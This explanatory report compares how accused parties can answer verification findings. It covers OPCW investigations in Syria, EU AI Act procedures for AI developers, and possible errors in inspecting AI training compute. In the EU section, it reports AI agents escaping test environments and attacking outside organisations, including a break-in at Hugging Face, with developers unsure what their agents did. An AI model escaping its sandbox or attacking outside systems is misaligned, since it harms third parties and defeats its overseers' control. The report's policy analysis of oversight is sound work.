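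The new government also has an interest in the outcome, which is a reason to want independent checks on its documents and witnesses. It gains by exposing its predecessor, and the Council restored Syria's voting rights on 9 July 2026, citing "constructive engagement" (Naharnet, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). That interest matters less for the bombs, since OPCW inspectors found them and will have been able to examine the fillings. In June, Russia, Assad's ally, questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame, and its delegate said that the organisation had "long ago compromised itself" (UN News, *Syria*). By September, Russia was commending Syria's progress in destroying the same weapons (The Times of Israel, *Syria has started destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials, UN envoy says*).

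Syria's full cooperation has not quickly resolved the old questions. By May 2026 the Secretariat had closed none of the 19 issues that were open when Assad fell. It suspects that more than 100 undeclared places were involved in the programme, and by then it had visited just over 20 places in all. Some evidence has gone missing under the new government. In January 2026 a team went to inspect a site in the Aleppo area where Syria had reported 75 undeclared cylinders, and found that they had disappeared. The Syrian army opened an investigation. Mines, damaged buildings and the destruction of records by Assad's officials also slow the work. The search was still producing finds in November, when a team identified what were probably pieces of equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تشيد بتعاون سوريا في تدمير أسلحة*, a report by Syria's state news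 agency, SANA.

### Douma: what Syria saw before the report

The second dispute concerned the deaths of dozens of people on the evening of 7 April 2018 in an apartment block in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus that government forces were attacking. Two yellow gas cylinders lay in the area, one on a roof terrace beside a hole in the concrete, the other on a bed in a room with a hole in its ceiling. Rescue workers and Western governments said helicopters had dropped them. Syria denied this, and Russia said the scene was staged.

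Both countries asked the OPCW to investigate. It sent its Fact-Finding Mission, set up in 2014 to determine whether toxic chemicals had been used as weapons, but not who had used them. The United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites on 14 April, a week before the team first entered Douma.

As the host, Syria knew which buildings the inspectors visited, and it could give them documents and suggest witnesses and places to examine. It claimed, for instance, that rebels had been making chemical weapons in a warehouse and another facility in the town. The inspectors visited both and found no sign of chemical weapons production.

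The Secretariat published an interim report on 6 July 2018. Laboratories had found no nerve agent, which weakened American suggestions in April that sarin might have been involved. They had found various chlorinated chemicals in samples taken near the cylinders. The inspectors were still studying how the cylinders had got there.

Syria therefore had nearly eight months to respond to the early chemical results. It is not publicly known to have received a draft of the final report, which the Secretariat issued on 1 March 2019, though it would have had a right to one after a challenge inspection. If Syria received no draft, this mattered most for the cylinders, because the engineering analysis first appeared in the final report. Syria could not have pointed out a mistaken measurement before governments read the conclusion.

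### Objections after publication

The inspectors found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon in Douma, and concluded that it was probably chlorine gas. Syria and Russia sent the Secretariat written objections that spring, making three main points.

They argued that people had carried the cylinders into place, since the damage looked too light for a fall from a helicopter and one cylinder had come to rest on a bed. The objection was reasonable, and calculation could test it. The Fact-Finding Mission had asked three outside experts to model the impacts, and the experts found the damage consistent with a fall. The inspectors thought that the cylinder in the bedroom had lost speed breaking through the roof and then bounced sideways.

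They also said that the traces might have come from household bleach or another ordinary source. This was a fair challenge to any single sample, but it was weaker against a pattern of chlorinated compounds at both places, near two ruptured cylinders.

Their argument about the victims was stronger. Chlorine smells and stings, and people usually try to escape it, yet many of the dead lay close together inside the building. The inspectors had never examined the bodies and admitted they could not link the victims' symptoms to one specific chemical. The final report thus left the cause of death unresolved, though not necessarily the question of whether someone had released chlorine.

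### Objections from inside the Secretariat

Two OPCW inspectors also had doubts. In June 2018 a chemist who had worked on the interim report complained by email that an edited draft overstated the evidence for chlorine and did not mention that the traces were found at very low concentrations. The version the Secretariat published two weeks later was more cautious, so his objection seems to have had some effect. In February 2019 Ian Henderson, an engineer and veteran inspector who had taken measurements in Douma, wrote an assessment that the cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. The final report did not include his assessment.

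Henderson's document leaked in May 2019 on the website of a group of British academics, and WikiLeaks published the email that November. Syria and Russia seized on both, and Henderson addressed members of the Security Council by video in January 2020.

Arias stood by the report. He said that Henderson's assessment concerned who was responsible, which the Fact-Finding Mission had no authority to decide, and that he had passed it to the new team with that authority. He also ordered an inquiry into the leaks. In February 2020 the investigators found that both men had broken their duty of confidentiality. They also said that Henderson was not a member of the mission and had worked without access to all its evidence. The chemist, they said, had left the OPCW in August 2018, before most of the analysis, and had never entered Douma.

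That is a good reason to give the final report more weight than the email, since the chemist could not have known the later results. It is a weaker reason to discount Henderson's argument, which rested on measurements that anyone with the data could recheck. The inquiry concerned the leaks and did not decide whether his engineering analysis was right.

An objection from an inspector like Henderson carries more weight than Syria's own comment because readers have less reason to suspect him of protecting the accused. He can still be wrong or know only part of the case, and other governments may try to recruit or pressure him. He is also bound by confidentiality in a way the state is not, so he can do little if his managers reject his view.

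Henderson's only way to record his disagreement under the Convention is the rule that lets inspectors attach differing observations to a final report. The rule doesn't specify whether an inspector can insist on this. The negotiators wrote it for inspections, and it is unclear whether it covers a Fact-Finding Mission, which the Director-General set up outside those procedures. Nobody attached a dissent to the Douma report. If the Secretariat had annexed Henderson's assessment in March 2019, together with the outside experts' reasons for disagreeing, governments could have compared the two immediately. Instead, they learned of the assessment from a leak, which made an ordinary technical disagreement look like a cover-up.

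### The report that named Syria

In June 2018 the member states voted to create an Investigation and Identification Team to identify those responsible for chemical attacks. According to the OPCW, the team's report on Douma, released on 27 January 2023, found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders between 19:10 and 19:40, and that the gas had killed 43 people the team could name and affected dozens more. The team also examined the theory that someone had staged the scene and found no concrete information to support it.

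Syria had a chance to influence this report but mostly declined it. It refused the investigators access to the sites and would not deal with them directly, although a 2013 Security Council resolution required it to cooperate. In 2021 it told the OPCW that an Israeli air strike had destroyed the two Douma cylinders. The Secretariat had told Syria not to move them, but they had been at a military site about 60 kilometres from where inspectors had last seen them. No one can measure them again, which makes it harder to prove that the first analysis was wrong.

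The attribution report is the better evidence on Douma, since it drew on more work and addressed the staging theory directly. A sceptic can reply that the OPCW produced both reports, but its investigators did not blame Assad's government for every attack. *The OPCW Disproves the Syrian Regime's Allegations About Two Incidents* (2024), by the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR), notes that the attribution team found the Islamic State group responsible for an attack on the town of Marea in 2015. It also counts five attacks that Assad's government reported to the Fact-Finding Mission and that inspectors could not confirm. SNHR treats this as proof that the government lied, but the inspectors said only that they lacked sufficient grounds. In one case nobody had analysed the victims' blood or kept their clothes, so the inspectors might have been unable to confirm even a real attack.

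Reports have linked the hidden munitions found in 2026 to the sarin attacks and not to the chlorine cylinders, so the discovery does not settle the argument about Douma. But it shows that Assad's government lied to the OPCW about its weapons, which is a reason to trust its other denials less. Syria's new authorities have offered the investigators access to witnesses and sites.

### Why nobody demanded a challenge inspection

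Greengarden argued that the United States, Britain and France should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of firing missiles. One of their targets was Barzah, which the OPCW had inspected twice in 2017 under a special Council decision. The second inspection found no violation of the Convention, but Syria had plenty of time to prepare for the first. On 19 January the Secretariat announced that the first inspection would take place ten days later, but Syria postponed it, citing security. Inspectors entered on 25 February, after 38 days' warning by Greengarden's count, and did not see every area.

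A challenge inspection would have cut that warning to about five days. It would have tested Barzah better than the 2017 visits did, and a Syrian refusal would have been a clear breach. It is less certain what inspectors would have found there. Greengarden suspected chlorine, which industry uses widely, and finding a few cylinders at a research centre would not have shown what anyone intended to do with them.

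Governments have said little publicly about why they did not request a challenge inspection, but several reasons fit the circumstances. Inspectors already had broad formal rights of access. A September 2013 Executive Council decision allowed them to visit any site that a member state identified as part of the programme, unless the Director-General considered the visit unwarranted, and the Security Council had ordered Syria to let them in. Syria disregarded such duties when it chose to, and a challenge inspection would not have given inspectors the power to force entry.

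The war was another obstacle. Gunmen attacked a fact-finding convoy in 2014, and a United Nations security team came under fire in Douma in April 2018. Syria could therefore have cited real danger to justify a delay it wanted anyway, and it might have gained weeks before any deadline for access began to run.

A request also has to name a location. The OPCW now suspects that there are more than 100 undeclared locations, and in 2026 it found the bombs with the help of Syrian officials, former weapons experts and captured records. It is not publicly known whether any foreign intelligence service knew those locations in 2018. If a government had named the wrong one, the inspection would have given Assad a report with no violations.

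Greengarden's argument is strongest when applied to a government that did know. The United States was confident enough in its intelligence to bomb Barzah and two sites near Homs, and if that intelligence was right, inspectors with a few days' notice might have collected samples there. The missiles left rubble, and seven months later inspectors at Barzah found the chemical that Syria never explained.

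## How AI companies can answer findings about their models today

No treaty in force appears to let international inspectors check how a country trains its AI models. But companies have to answer findings about their models from the European Union's regulator and from outside testers. This section describes the rights of reply those companies have, which are a useful comparison because a treaty on AI training would produce disputes between states and inspectors over similar facts, such as how much computing went into a model and what the model can do.

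The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, sets rules for companies that provide "general-purpose" AI models, the versatile kind behind chatbots. Some of these models could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone make a chemical weapon. The Act calls them models "with systemic risk" and requires their developers to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

### Arguing with a number

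The Act first sorts models by how much computation their training took, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *EU AI Act*, a compliance guide, gives the threshold as 10^25 FLOP, above which the Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk. A company usually knows in advance that it will cross the threshold because, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* points out, training takes planning and companies reserve the computing power beforehand.

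According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, which reproduces the EU law as amended to July 2026, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. With that notification, it may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the arguments as too weak, the model is still classed as posing systemic risk. Article 52 sets no deadline for this decision and does not suspend the company's duties in the meantime.

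Here the company accepts the count and argues about what it means, like a state that explains the missing drums with a shipping note. Article 52 has no separate procedure for disputing the count, which matters because estimates of training compute can be wrong. A company that put its own total at 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the threshold, would have no reason to notify, but the Commission could still designate the model if it thought the true figure was higher and the model dangerous.

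The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using other criteria. The developer may then ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for new reasons that have arisen since the decision. It could therefore argue that the model had become less risky compared with newer ones, but not that the Commission had misread a test result when it made the decision. The wording does not give even this right to a company whose model crossed the threshold and whose arguments failed.

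### From a question to a fine

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, to ask a developer for documents and set a deadline for the answer. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* allows it to test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can then ask the company to fix a problem, restrict sales of the model or withdraw it.

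Two further rules guarantee the company a hearing. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* explains that the company's basic procedural rights under the Act come from an older product-safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). Under that law, an authority must state its exact grounds for a measure and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply before it acts. The European Commission's *Article 101* requires the Commission to send preliminary findings and hear the company before imposing a fine, which can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the company at least 21 days to answer those findings. An earlier draft set the minimum at 14 days, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine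 AI model providers*.

An invented company, Larkfield, might go through the procedure as follows.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | How Larkfield can reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Larkfield reserves chips for a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP | It has until 15 March to notify the Commission and argue for an exception |
| 3 May | The Commission rejects its arguments | Article 52 offers no reassessment |
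| 10 May | The AI Office asks about safety tests and wants answers by 7 June | It can ask for more time before 7 June |
| 28 June | The AI Office finds the answers insufficient and requests access to the model | It can object that an appointed expert is not independent |
| 16 August | The Commission proposes to keep the model off the market until Larkfield fixes a fault | It has until at least 30 August |
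| 6 September | The Commission sends preliminary findings, with a fine in view | It has until at least 27 September |

The law sets only the two weeks in March, the ten working days in August and the 21 days in September. The other intervals are guesses, and a real case could take far longer.

Suppose the experts reported that the model could break into a hospital's computers, but they had tested it without a safeguard that customers cannot switch off. To show this, Larkfield would need to know how they had run the test. It might have no record of its own, because the Commission can require a company to disable logging of the testers' work. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since a developer that could see the test questions might train its model to pass them, but it leaves an innocent company with less evidence than a state that keeps duplicates of the samples chemical inspectors take.

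Larkfield can see the Commission's file only after it receives preliminary findings. It would therefore have no right to the file when it answers the August proposal to keep its model off the market, and would have to rely on the grounds the Commission gave. In September it would get every document mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts blacked out. Normally, only named outside lawyers and experts may see the rest of the file in full, and they may not share it with Larkfield's engineers, who would be most likely to spot the missing safeguard.

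Larkfield can make its case in up to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. It can extend a deadline if the company asks in time and gives good reasons, but must consider whether the extra time would harm the investigation.

A company would gain little by stalling until the Commission could no longer fine it. The Commission has five years from the end of the breach to impose a fine, and each information request or other investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. It can also fine a company for failing to answer a request or for giving a misleading answer.

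In urgent cases the Commission can act before hearing the company. The implementing regulation lets it order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if it makes an initial finding of a breach and there is a risk of serious damage. The older product-safety law then requires a hearing as soon as possible and a prompt review. This prevents a company in breach from using its reply to keep selling the model, but a company that has done nothing wrong might lose several weeks of sales. The measures named in the implementing regulation's interim rule and in Article 93 mainly concern what a company does with a model once it exists, and neither provision mentions stopping a training run.

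A company can also settle by offering to reduce a risk. The Commission may then make that promise binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. This is quick, but nobody has to decide whether the original finding was right. Larkfield might agree to add a second safeguard it does not need because that is cheaper than proving the experts wrong.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

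The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with companies as the Commission's "first tool of choice" and says it keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. Mistakes that companies correct in these talks will probably leave little public trace, like the discrepancies that IAEA inspectors clear up before reporting to the Board.

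The first formal requests for information followed within a month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, so the Commission may have sent them in batches. One set of questions covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

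The Commission then turned to a series of incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from test environments and attacked outside organisations. In the best-known case, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reported that on 11 September a Commission spokesman said companies should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Office was analysing the companies' first replies. On 6 November the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe.

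Virkkunen added that the companies had reported incidents but sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. A company can therefore give an incomplete answer without meaning to deceive. Inspectors of AI training would have the same problem if a state relied on its companies' records.

The companies might also dispute whether the Act applies. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official answered that the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. This is the Commission's reading, and a court could reject it.

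Public accounts up to early December 2026 describe questions to companies but no preliminary findings about an AI model, so the 21-day right of reply seems untested. The Commission can be slow to issue preliminary findings under its other laws. *Meta faces fines* (2026) reported that the Commission sent Meta preliminary findings about scam advertisements on 3 December, in an investigation it had opened in April 2024, and that Meta would have the coming months to defend itself.

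### When the developer reviews the tester's report

Developers also let outside organisations test their models by agreement. METR, an American non-profit research group, measures how well models can carry out long tasks on their own. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, but it too depends on developers' cooperation, because British law does not let it demand access to a model. The terms on which a developer sees a draft of the findings therefore come mainly from these agreements, which are often private.

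METR's August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR added that this was not true of any other report on its website at the time. The requirement gave OpenAI much more power than an inspected state has after a challenge inspection, when the state can propose changes but the Secretariat has the final say. Because METR disclosed the requirement, readers could take possible changes into account, but they could not tell whether OpenAI had made any.

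There seems to be no public example of a METR or AI Security Institute draft report alongside the final version, with the developer's corrections marked. Such examples would show whether developers mostly correct errors, protect trade secrets or soften unwelcome conclusions. Even a tester with full control of its text may hesitate to offend a developer whose next model it needs to access.

The Commission's experts have more protection from this pressure. The Commission must consider any contracts an expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous twelve months when it judges the expert's independence, so an evaluator that regularly works for developers might struggle to qualify. The company can object to an expert, but neither the Act nor the implementing regulation gives it a right to see a draft of the expert's report or edit it.

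### What states could copy

A treaty between states could adopt several of the EU's rules with little change. It could require inspectors to give exact grounds for a finding and hand over the documents they cite, and it could let the deciding body ignore late answers. These rules would have helped in the dispute over Iran, which complained that the IAEA had drawn conclusions it had never put to Iran. A treaty could also require each report to list the changes made at the inspected state's request, which would avoid the kind of uncertainty that surrounds OpenAI's review.

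A treaty organisation would find it harder to copy the practice of letting outside specialists see secret evidence. A company's lawyers can lose their livelihoods if they break a confidentiality agreement that a regulator enforces. But a government might press its expert adviser to reveal what an enemy's intelligence service had found, and the treaty organisation could do little to protect or punish the adviser.

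The EU's fines and recalls depend on its authority over companies that want to sell in Europe. The Commission both investigates the company and decides the case, so the company's main protection against a mistake is the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A treaty organisation usually separates the two roles, but an inspected state may have no court to appeal to if the deciding body gets the facts wrong. States could agree to create one, as EU members have. If they did not, an order to suspend a training run while the state replied would work only if the state obeyed it or other governments enforced it.

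## Mistakes an inspectorate could make about AI training

No treaty in force appears to open AI training to international inspectors. The nearest recent document is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and technology executives signed in September 2026, and it gives foreign inspectors no role. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes it as a voluntary framework. Companies promise to work with an outside auditor, but the accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method.

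*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) calls for urgent international legal efforts. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments could constrain AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, went further and drafted a whole treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to stop the race towards AI that outperforms people at everything. Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, bans further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP, and requires inspectors' approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP. States would also have to declare any group of AI chips more powerful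 than sixteen H100s, a common Nvidia chip. The drafters admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and Scher and colleagues (2026) kept that admission in the version published in July 2026.

An inspectorate enforcing limits on AI training could wrongly find that a state has missing chips, an undeclared data centre or a training run above the limit, or that it declared training as inference, which means running a finished model.

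### Chips that inspectors cannot find

Under MIRI's draft, each state would file a register of the chips in its larger clusters, listing their location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers. The state would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would compare the register with their own counts.

The chips that inspectors find could differ from those in the register for many innocent reasons. A data centre might have sent faulty chips back to the maker or put spares in an unlisted storeroom. A clerk might have counted an eight-chip server as one chip, or copied a serial number wrongly. The register might be two months old.

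Under the draft, a broken chip counts as working until the treaty's technical body certifies its destruction. A state would therefore be in breach if a technician threw away a burnt-out chip, even though the chip could never train anything again. The rule is still sensible, because without it a cheating state could easily explain missing chips by claiming they had broken.

Unlike a nuclear material balance, which can be slightly off because uranium is hard to measure, a count of chips has no margin of error. If the shipping records are right and 300 chips are missing, those chips are somewhere else. The state's best evidence is a repair record that someone outside its control can confirm, such as a foreign manufacturer's receipt listing serial numbers. A receipt from one of the state's own companies is weaker evidence, and inspectors would want to see the returned chips.

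None of this requires access to a model. Inspectors can read serial numbers with the machines switched off. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors could also install cameras to make sure that counted chips stay where they are. Future chips might report their location by exchanging signals with servers around the world, since the delay limits how far away a chip can be. An honest state could use those signals to find a lost crate of chips. The signals would not settle a dispute with a capable government, which might extract a chip's secret key and fake its location.

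### An invented case of 2,400 missing chips

Suppose that manufacturers have shipped 100,000 chips to a country and inspectors find 97,600. Each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second, about as many as an H100, and a developer would get 35% of that speed on average. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the 2,400 missing chips could perform:

2,400 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 million ≈ 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP

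That is more than six times MIRI's limit for a new model, and more than the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues give for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. From these figures alone, an inspectorate might report that the state could have trained a banned model in secret.

The state replies that it returned 1,400 chips to the manufacturer and holds 700 as spares in two warehouses. Inspectors match the serial numbers of the returned chips at the manufacturer's plant. They count both warehouses on the same day, so that nobody can move spares between them to be counted twice. The inspectors account for all 2,100 chips.

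| | Missing chips | Possible computation in 90 days | Compared with the draft's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reply | 2,400 | 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP | Above the ban on new models |
| After the reply | 300 | 8 × 10^23 FLOP | Below that ban, but above the ban on further training of an existing model |

The state's reply resolves the most serious suspicion and accounts for seven eighths of the shortfall, but it does not clear the state. The remaining 300 chips could still do about eight times as much further training as the draft allows, so the inspectors would be right to keep asking about them. They should not say that the state performed the 8 × 10^23 FLOP, because the calculation shows only what the chips could have done if someone had connected them and run them for the whole period.

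The remaining chips might also have an innocent history. The draft lets groups of up to sixteen H100-equivalents stay outside declared data centres. If a dealer had sold the 300 chips in small lots to universities around the country, the only breach might be missing transfer notices. Sales records would show this, and inspectors could visit a few buyers without warning.

### A building that looks like a data centre

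*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) recommends several ways to find undeclared data centres, including using satellites to detect the heat that computers give off and having governments look for unusual electricity use, chip imports or payments.

Heat and electricity use can point inspectors to the wrong building, because cryptocurrency mines and ordinary data centres that store company files also run hot and use a lot of electricity. A surge of chip imports far beyond the needs of declared facilities might mean that an importer is stocking up before an export ban or passing the chips on to a buyer in another country, so Wasil and colleagues go too far when they write that such a surge "would indicate non-compliance".

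A state might also fail to declare a cluster because it did not know about it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which a university department could afford. Two eight-chip servers would be exactly at MIRI's limit, and a third in the same building would exceed it. Two small clusters could also exceed it if a fast enough cable connected them, because the draft treats connected chips as one cluster.

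The state could offer electricity bills, equipment invoices and a tour. Documents alone would not be enough, since Wasil and colleagues warn that a government might disguise a data centre as a power plant. A guilty state and an innocent one would both say the site was a power plant, and only a visit would show which was telling the truth.

Inspectors on such a visit would need to know what hardware the building contains, but not what it is computing. The state could blank the screens, lock away the disks and let an inspector open a random selection of cabinets. Military computing centres are harder to inspect, and MIRI's draft allows for fewer foreign visitors and more automatic monitoring there.

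No state can prove that it has no hidden data centre. The closest it can come is to account for its chips. In the invented case, once the 2,100 chips have been located, an unexplained building, even if its roof is hot, can contain at most 300 of the recorded chips.

### A run above the limit

Inspectors could estimate the size of a training run by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the time they ran and the share of that speed the developer achieved. The last figure is easy to get wrong. A run on 1,000 chips for 30 days at 35% of full speed comes to about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the threshold for MIRI's proposed ban. If inspectors assumed 50%, they would calculate 1.3 × 10^24 and wrongly accuse the state of a breach.

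Number formats cause a similar problem. Chips can work with shorter, less precise numbers, and an H100 performs roughly twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The draft counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual total, whichever is higher, so inspectors who guessed the wrong format could miscount the total by a factor of two.

Inspectors and developers could also honestly disagree about what belongs to a training run. Developers often make many trial runs to choose the best settings before the main one. MIRI's definition of a training run includes large searches of this kind, but a developer might have reported only the final run. The state's declaration could then be wrong even if its arithmetic was correct.

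Electricity records can rule out large errors, but Wasil and colleagues say that current methods of converting energy into FLOP may detect only large violations. A job log is better evidence. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips did, inspectors check the records, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

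In the 30-day example, 1,000 chips provide 720,000 chip-hours. If inspectors have verified that permitted jobs used 650,000 of them, 70,000 remain. Even at full speed, the chips could perform only 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP in that time, a quarter of the limit for a new model, so the state has answered the suspicion without having to explain every hour.

A dishonest operator could invent the log. Inspectors could guard against this by having randomly chosen jobs rerun and comparing the results with those recorded. If 100 entries in a log of 10,000 were false, rerunning 300 would expose at least one about 95% of the time. An honest operator could still fail such a test, because large calculations spread over many chips do not always repeat exactly. The treaty would need to set in advance how close a match must be, or the reruns would become another source of false findings.

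Rerunning the jobs means handling the developer's code and perhaps its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and its owner's most valuable secret. Scher and Thiergart propose using a data centre that both sides trust not to leak information, though they call such shared trust "a tall order". Inspectors would learn whether the results matched without seeing the weights.

### Training declared as inference

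Chips that are training a model together usually exchange far more data than chips that are answering users' questions. Heavy traffic between chips would therefore be suspicious at a data centre declared as inference-only.

An inspectorate could mistake heavy communication between chips for a sign of training. A very large finished model may be spread over many chips that have to communicate constantly, and weather simulations and copying a model to new machines also move a lot of data. Even if the chips are being used for training, it could be legal, because MIRI's draft leaves runs below 10^22 FLOP unmonitored.

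Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably use power consumption and similar outside measurements to tell these activities apart if a government were trying to deceive them. They think it might work if inspectors had temporary access to the code, which would let them measure known jobs and learn what each looks like. An innocent state could offer this itself by rerunning the disputed job under supervision, so that inspectors could record its power use and network traffic and compare them with the original measurements.

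Other methods would make the dispute less likely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists sensors that record power use and devices that intercept data passing between chips. Scher and Thiergart prefer to restrict the connections between chips. For example, chips could be placed in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and only a slow link to the rest of the data centre. The slow link would be enough for a chatbot to send out its answers, but too slow for the groups to train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors could check the cables without looking at any data.

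A secure processor attached to each chip could save snapshots of its memory and compare them with the declared job. An innocent operator would have a record it could not have edited, and its secrets would stay on site. Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready for existing chips after less than two years of design and testing, but wrote that the vast majority of the methods they examined needed years of research.

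Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after about five years of serious effort. An accused state might therefore have truthful records but no trusted way to confirm them without showing its model to a rival.

MIRI's draft deals with that gap by requiring the state to keep its chips switched off, under continuous checks, if the technical body thinks its methods cannot provide enough assurance. This avoids accusing an innocent state of cheating, but the state loses the use of its data centre, which may matter more to it than the accusation.

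### What an accused state could say under the proposals

The main proposals cover how to detect violations in much more detail than how to correct mistakes. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues left the question of how an institution should handle possible violations to future work.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. The agency compares what a state reports, what inspectors find and what it learns elsewhere, which may reveal an error in one of these sources. For AI, Krawec suggests a public database of open sources, more voluntary reporting by developers, and confidential inventories of the hardware in each data centre. She considers the inventories the least feasible at present because no central body exists to demand them. Her account of these tools does not explain how a state or company would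 answer when the sources disagreed, although the IAEA's own practice is to ask the state for an explanation.

In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose a new inspectorate modelled partly on the OPCW. The proposal came out of a research event at Uppsala University in April 2026.

| Proposal | Questions and replies | Inspections | Disputes |
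|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The state acknowledges a concern within 36 hours and clarifies within five days | The United States and China must both approve a challenge inspection; access within 24 hours | Their council decides |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Nothing | Routine, at a state's request, or after an anomaly | Nothing |
| Krawec | Nothing on replying to a discrepancy | Inspection data as one of three sources to compare | Nothing |
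| Harack and colleagues | No section on replies | Human inspectors as one method among several | No section on disputes |

Only MIRI's draft gives the accused state a written procedure. It adopts the Chemical Weapons Convention's right to seek clarification, halves the time for an answer to five days, and notes that even this might be too long. It omits the stage at which the inspected state sees a draft of the final report and proposes changes, and its articles on inspections and disputes give that state no right to comment on the inspectors' findings. In the missing-chip case, the state could explain the returns when another government raised the matter, but it would have no set opportunity to point out that the inspectors had then missed a warehouse.

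The council that decides these cases would at first have two members, the United States and China, and would act only when both agreed. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps that arrangement. The text does not require a member to stand aside when it is under suspicion, so either country could block an inspection of its own data centres or a finding against itself. Any finding against these two leading AI powers, true or false, would therefore be almost impossible. Every other country could be inspected without having a vote.

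*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a council of fifteen that approved inspections by majority vote, so an accused great power could have been outvoted. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by excluding both the accuser and the accused from the decision.

Under the later draft, both the inspected state and the state that asked for the inspection must also approve the inspectors. The inspected state could use this power to keep out a known spy, but if it were hiding a violation, it could also reject every specialist who can read a job log, much as Syria refused a visa to the OPCW team's lead technical expert. The technical body would help states agree on lists of approved inspectors beforehand, which should limit the problem.

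Confidentiality is weaker for countries other than the United States and China. Inspectors must protect a state's sensitive information, but the technical body passes everything it receives to those two governments unfiltered. A French or Indian company that handed over its job logs to disprove an accusation would be giving them to the governments of its two largest competitors, so it might reasonably prefer to leave a false finding uncorrected.

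A mistake could have very serious consequences, because the draft allows states to sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware as a last resort if they have "credible evidence" of a dangerous violation. In ordinary cases they must first try other measures, such as sanctions. The drafters say they kept the deadlines short in the hope that governments would wait for the council's ruling. But no article requires governments to wait in an emergency, and the council reviews an attack only after it has happened.

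### Inspections that no government has to request

Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that challenge inspections go unused when the suspected state has a powerful protector, and that verification should not depend on one government being willing to accuse another. They would continuously monitor electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services. Signs of unusual computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection.

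An inspection triggered by a sensor would be less insulting to an innocent state than one demanded by a rival, but using sensors this way could also lead to many more inspections. If a country has 200 data centres, inspectors check one reading from each every day, and one reading in 1,000 is a false alarm, there would be about 73 needless inspections a year. MIRI's draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country.

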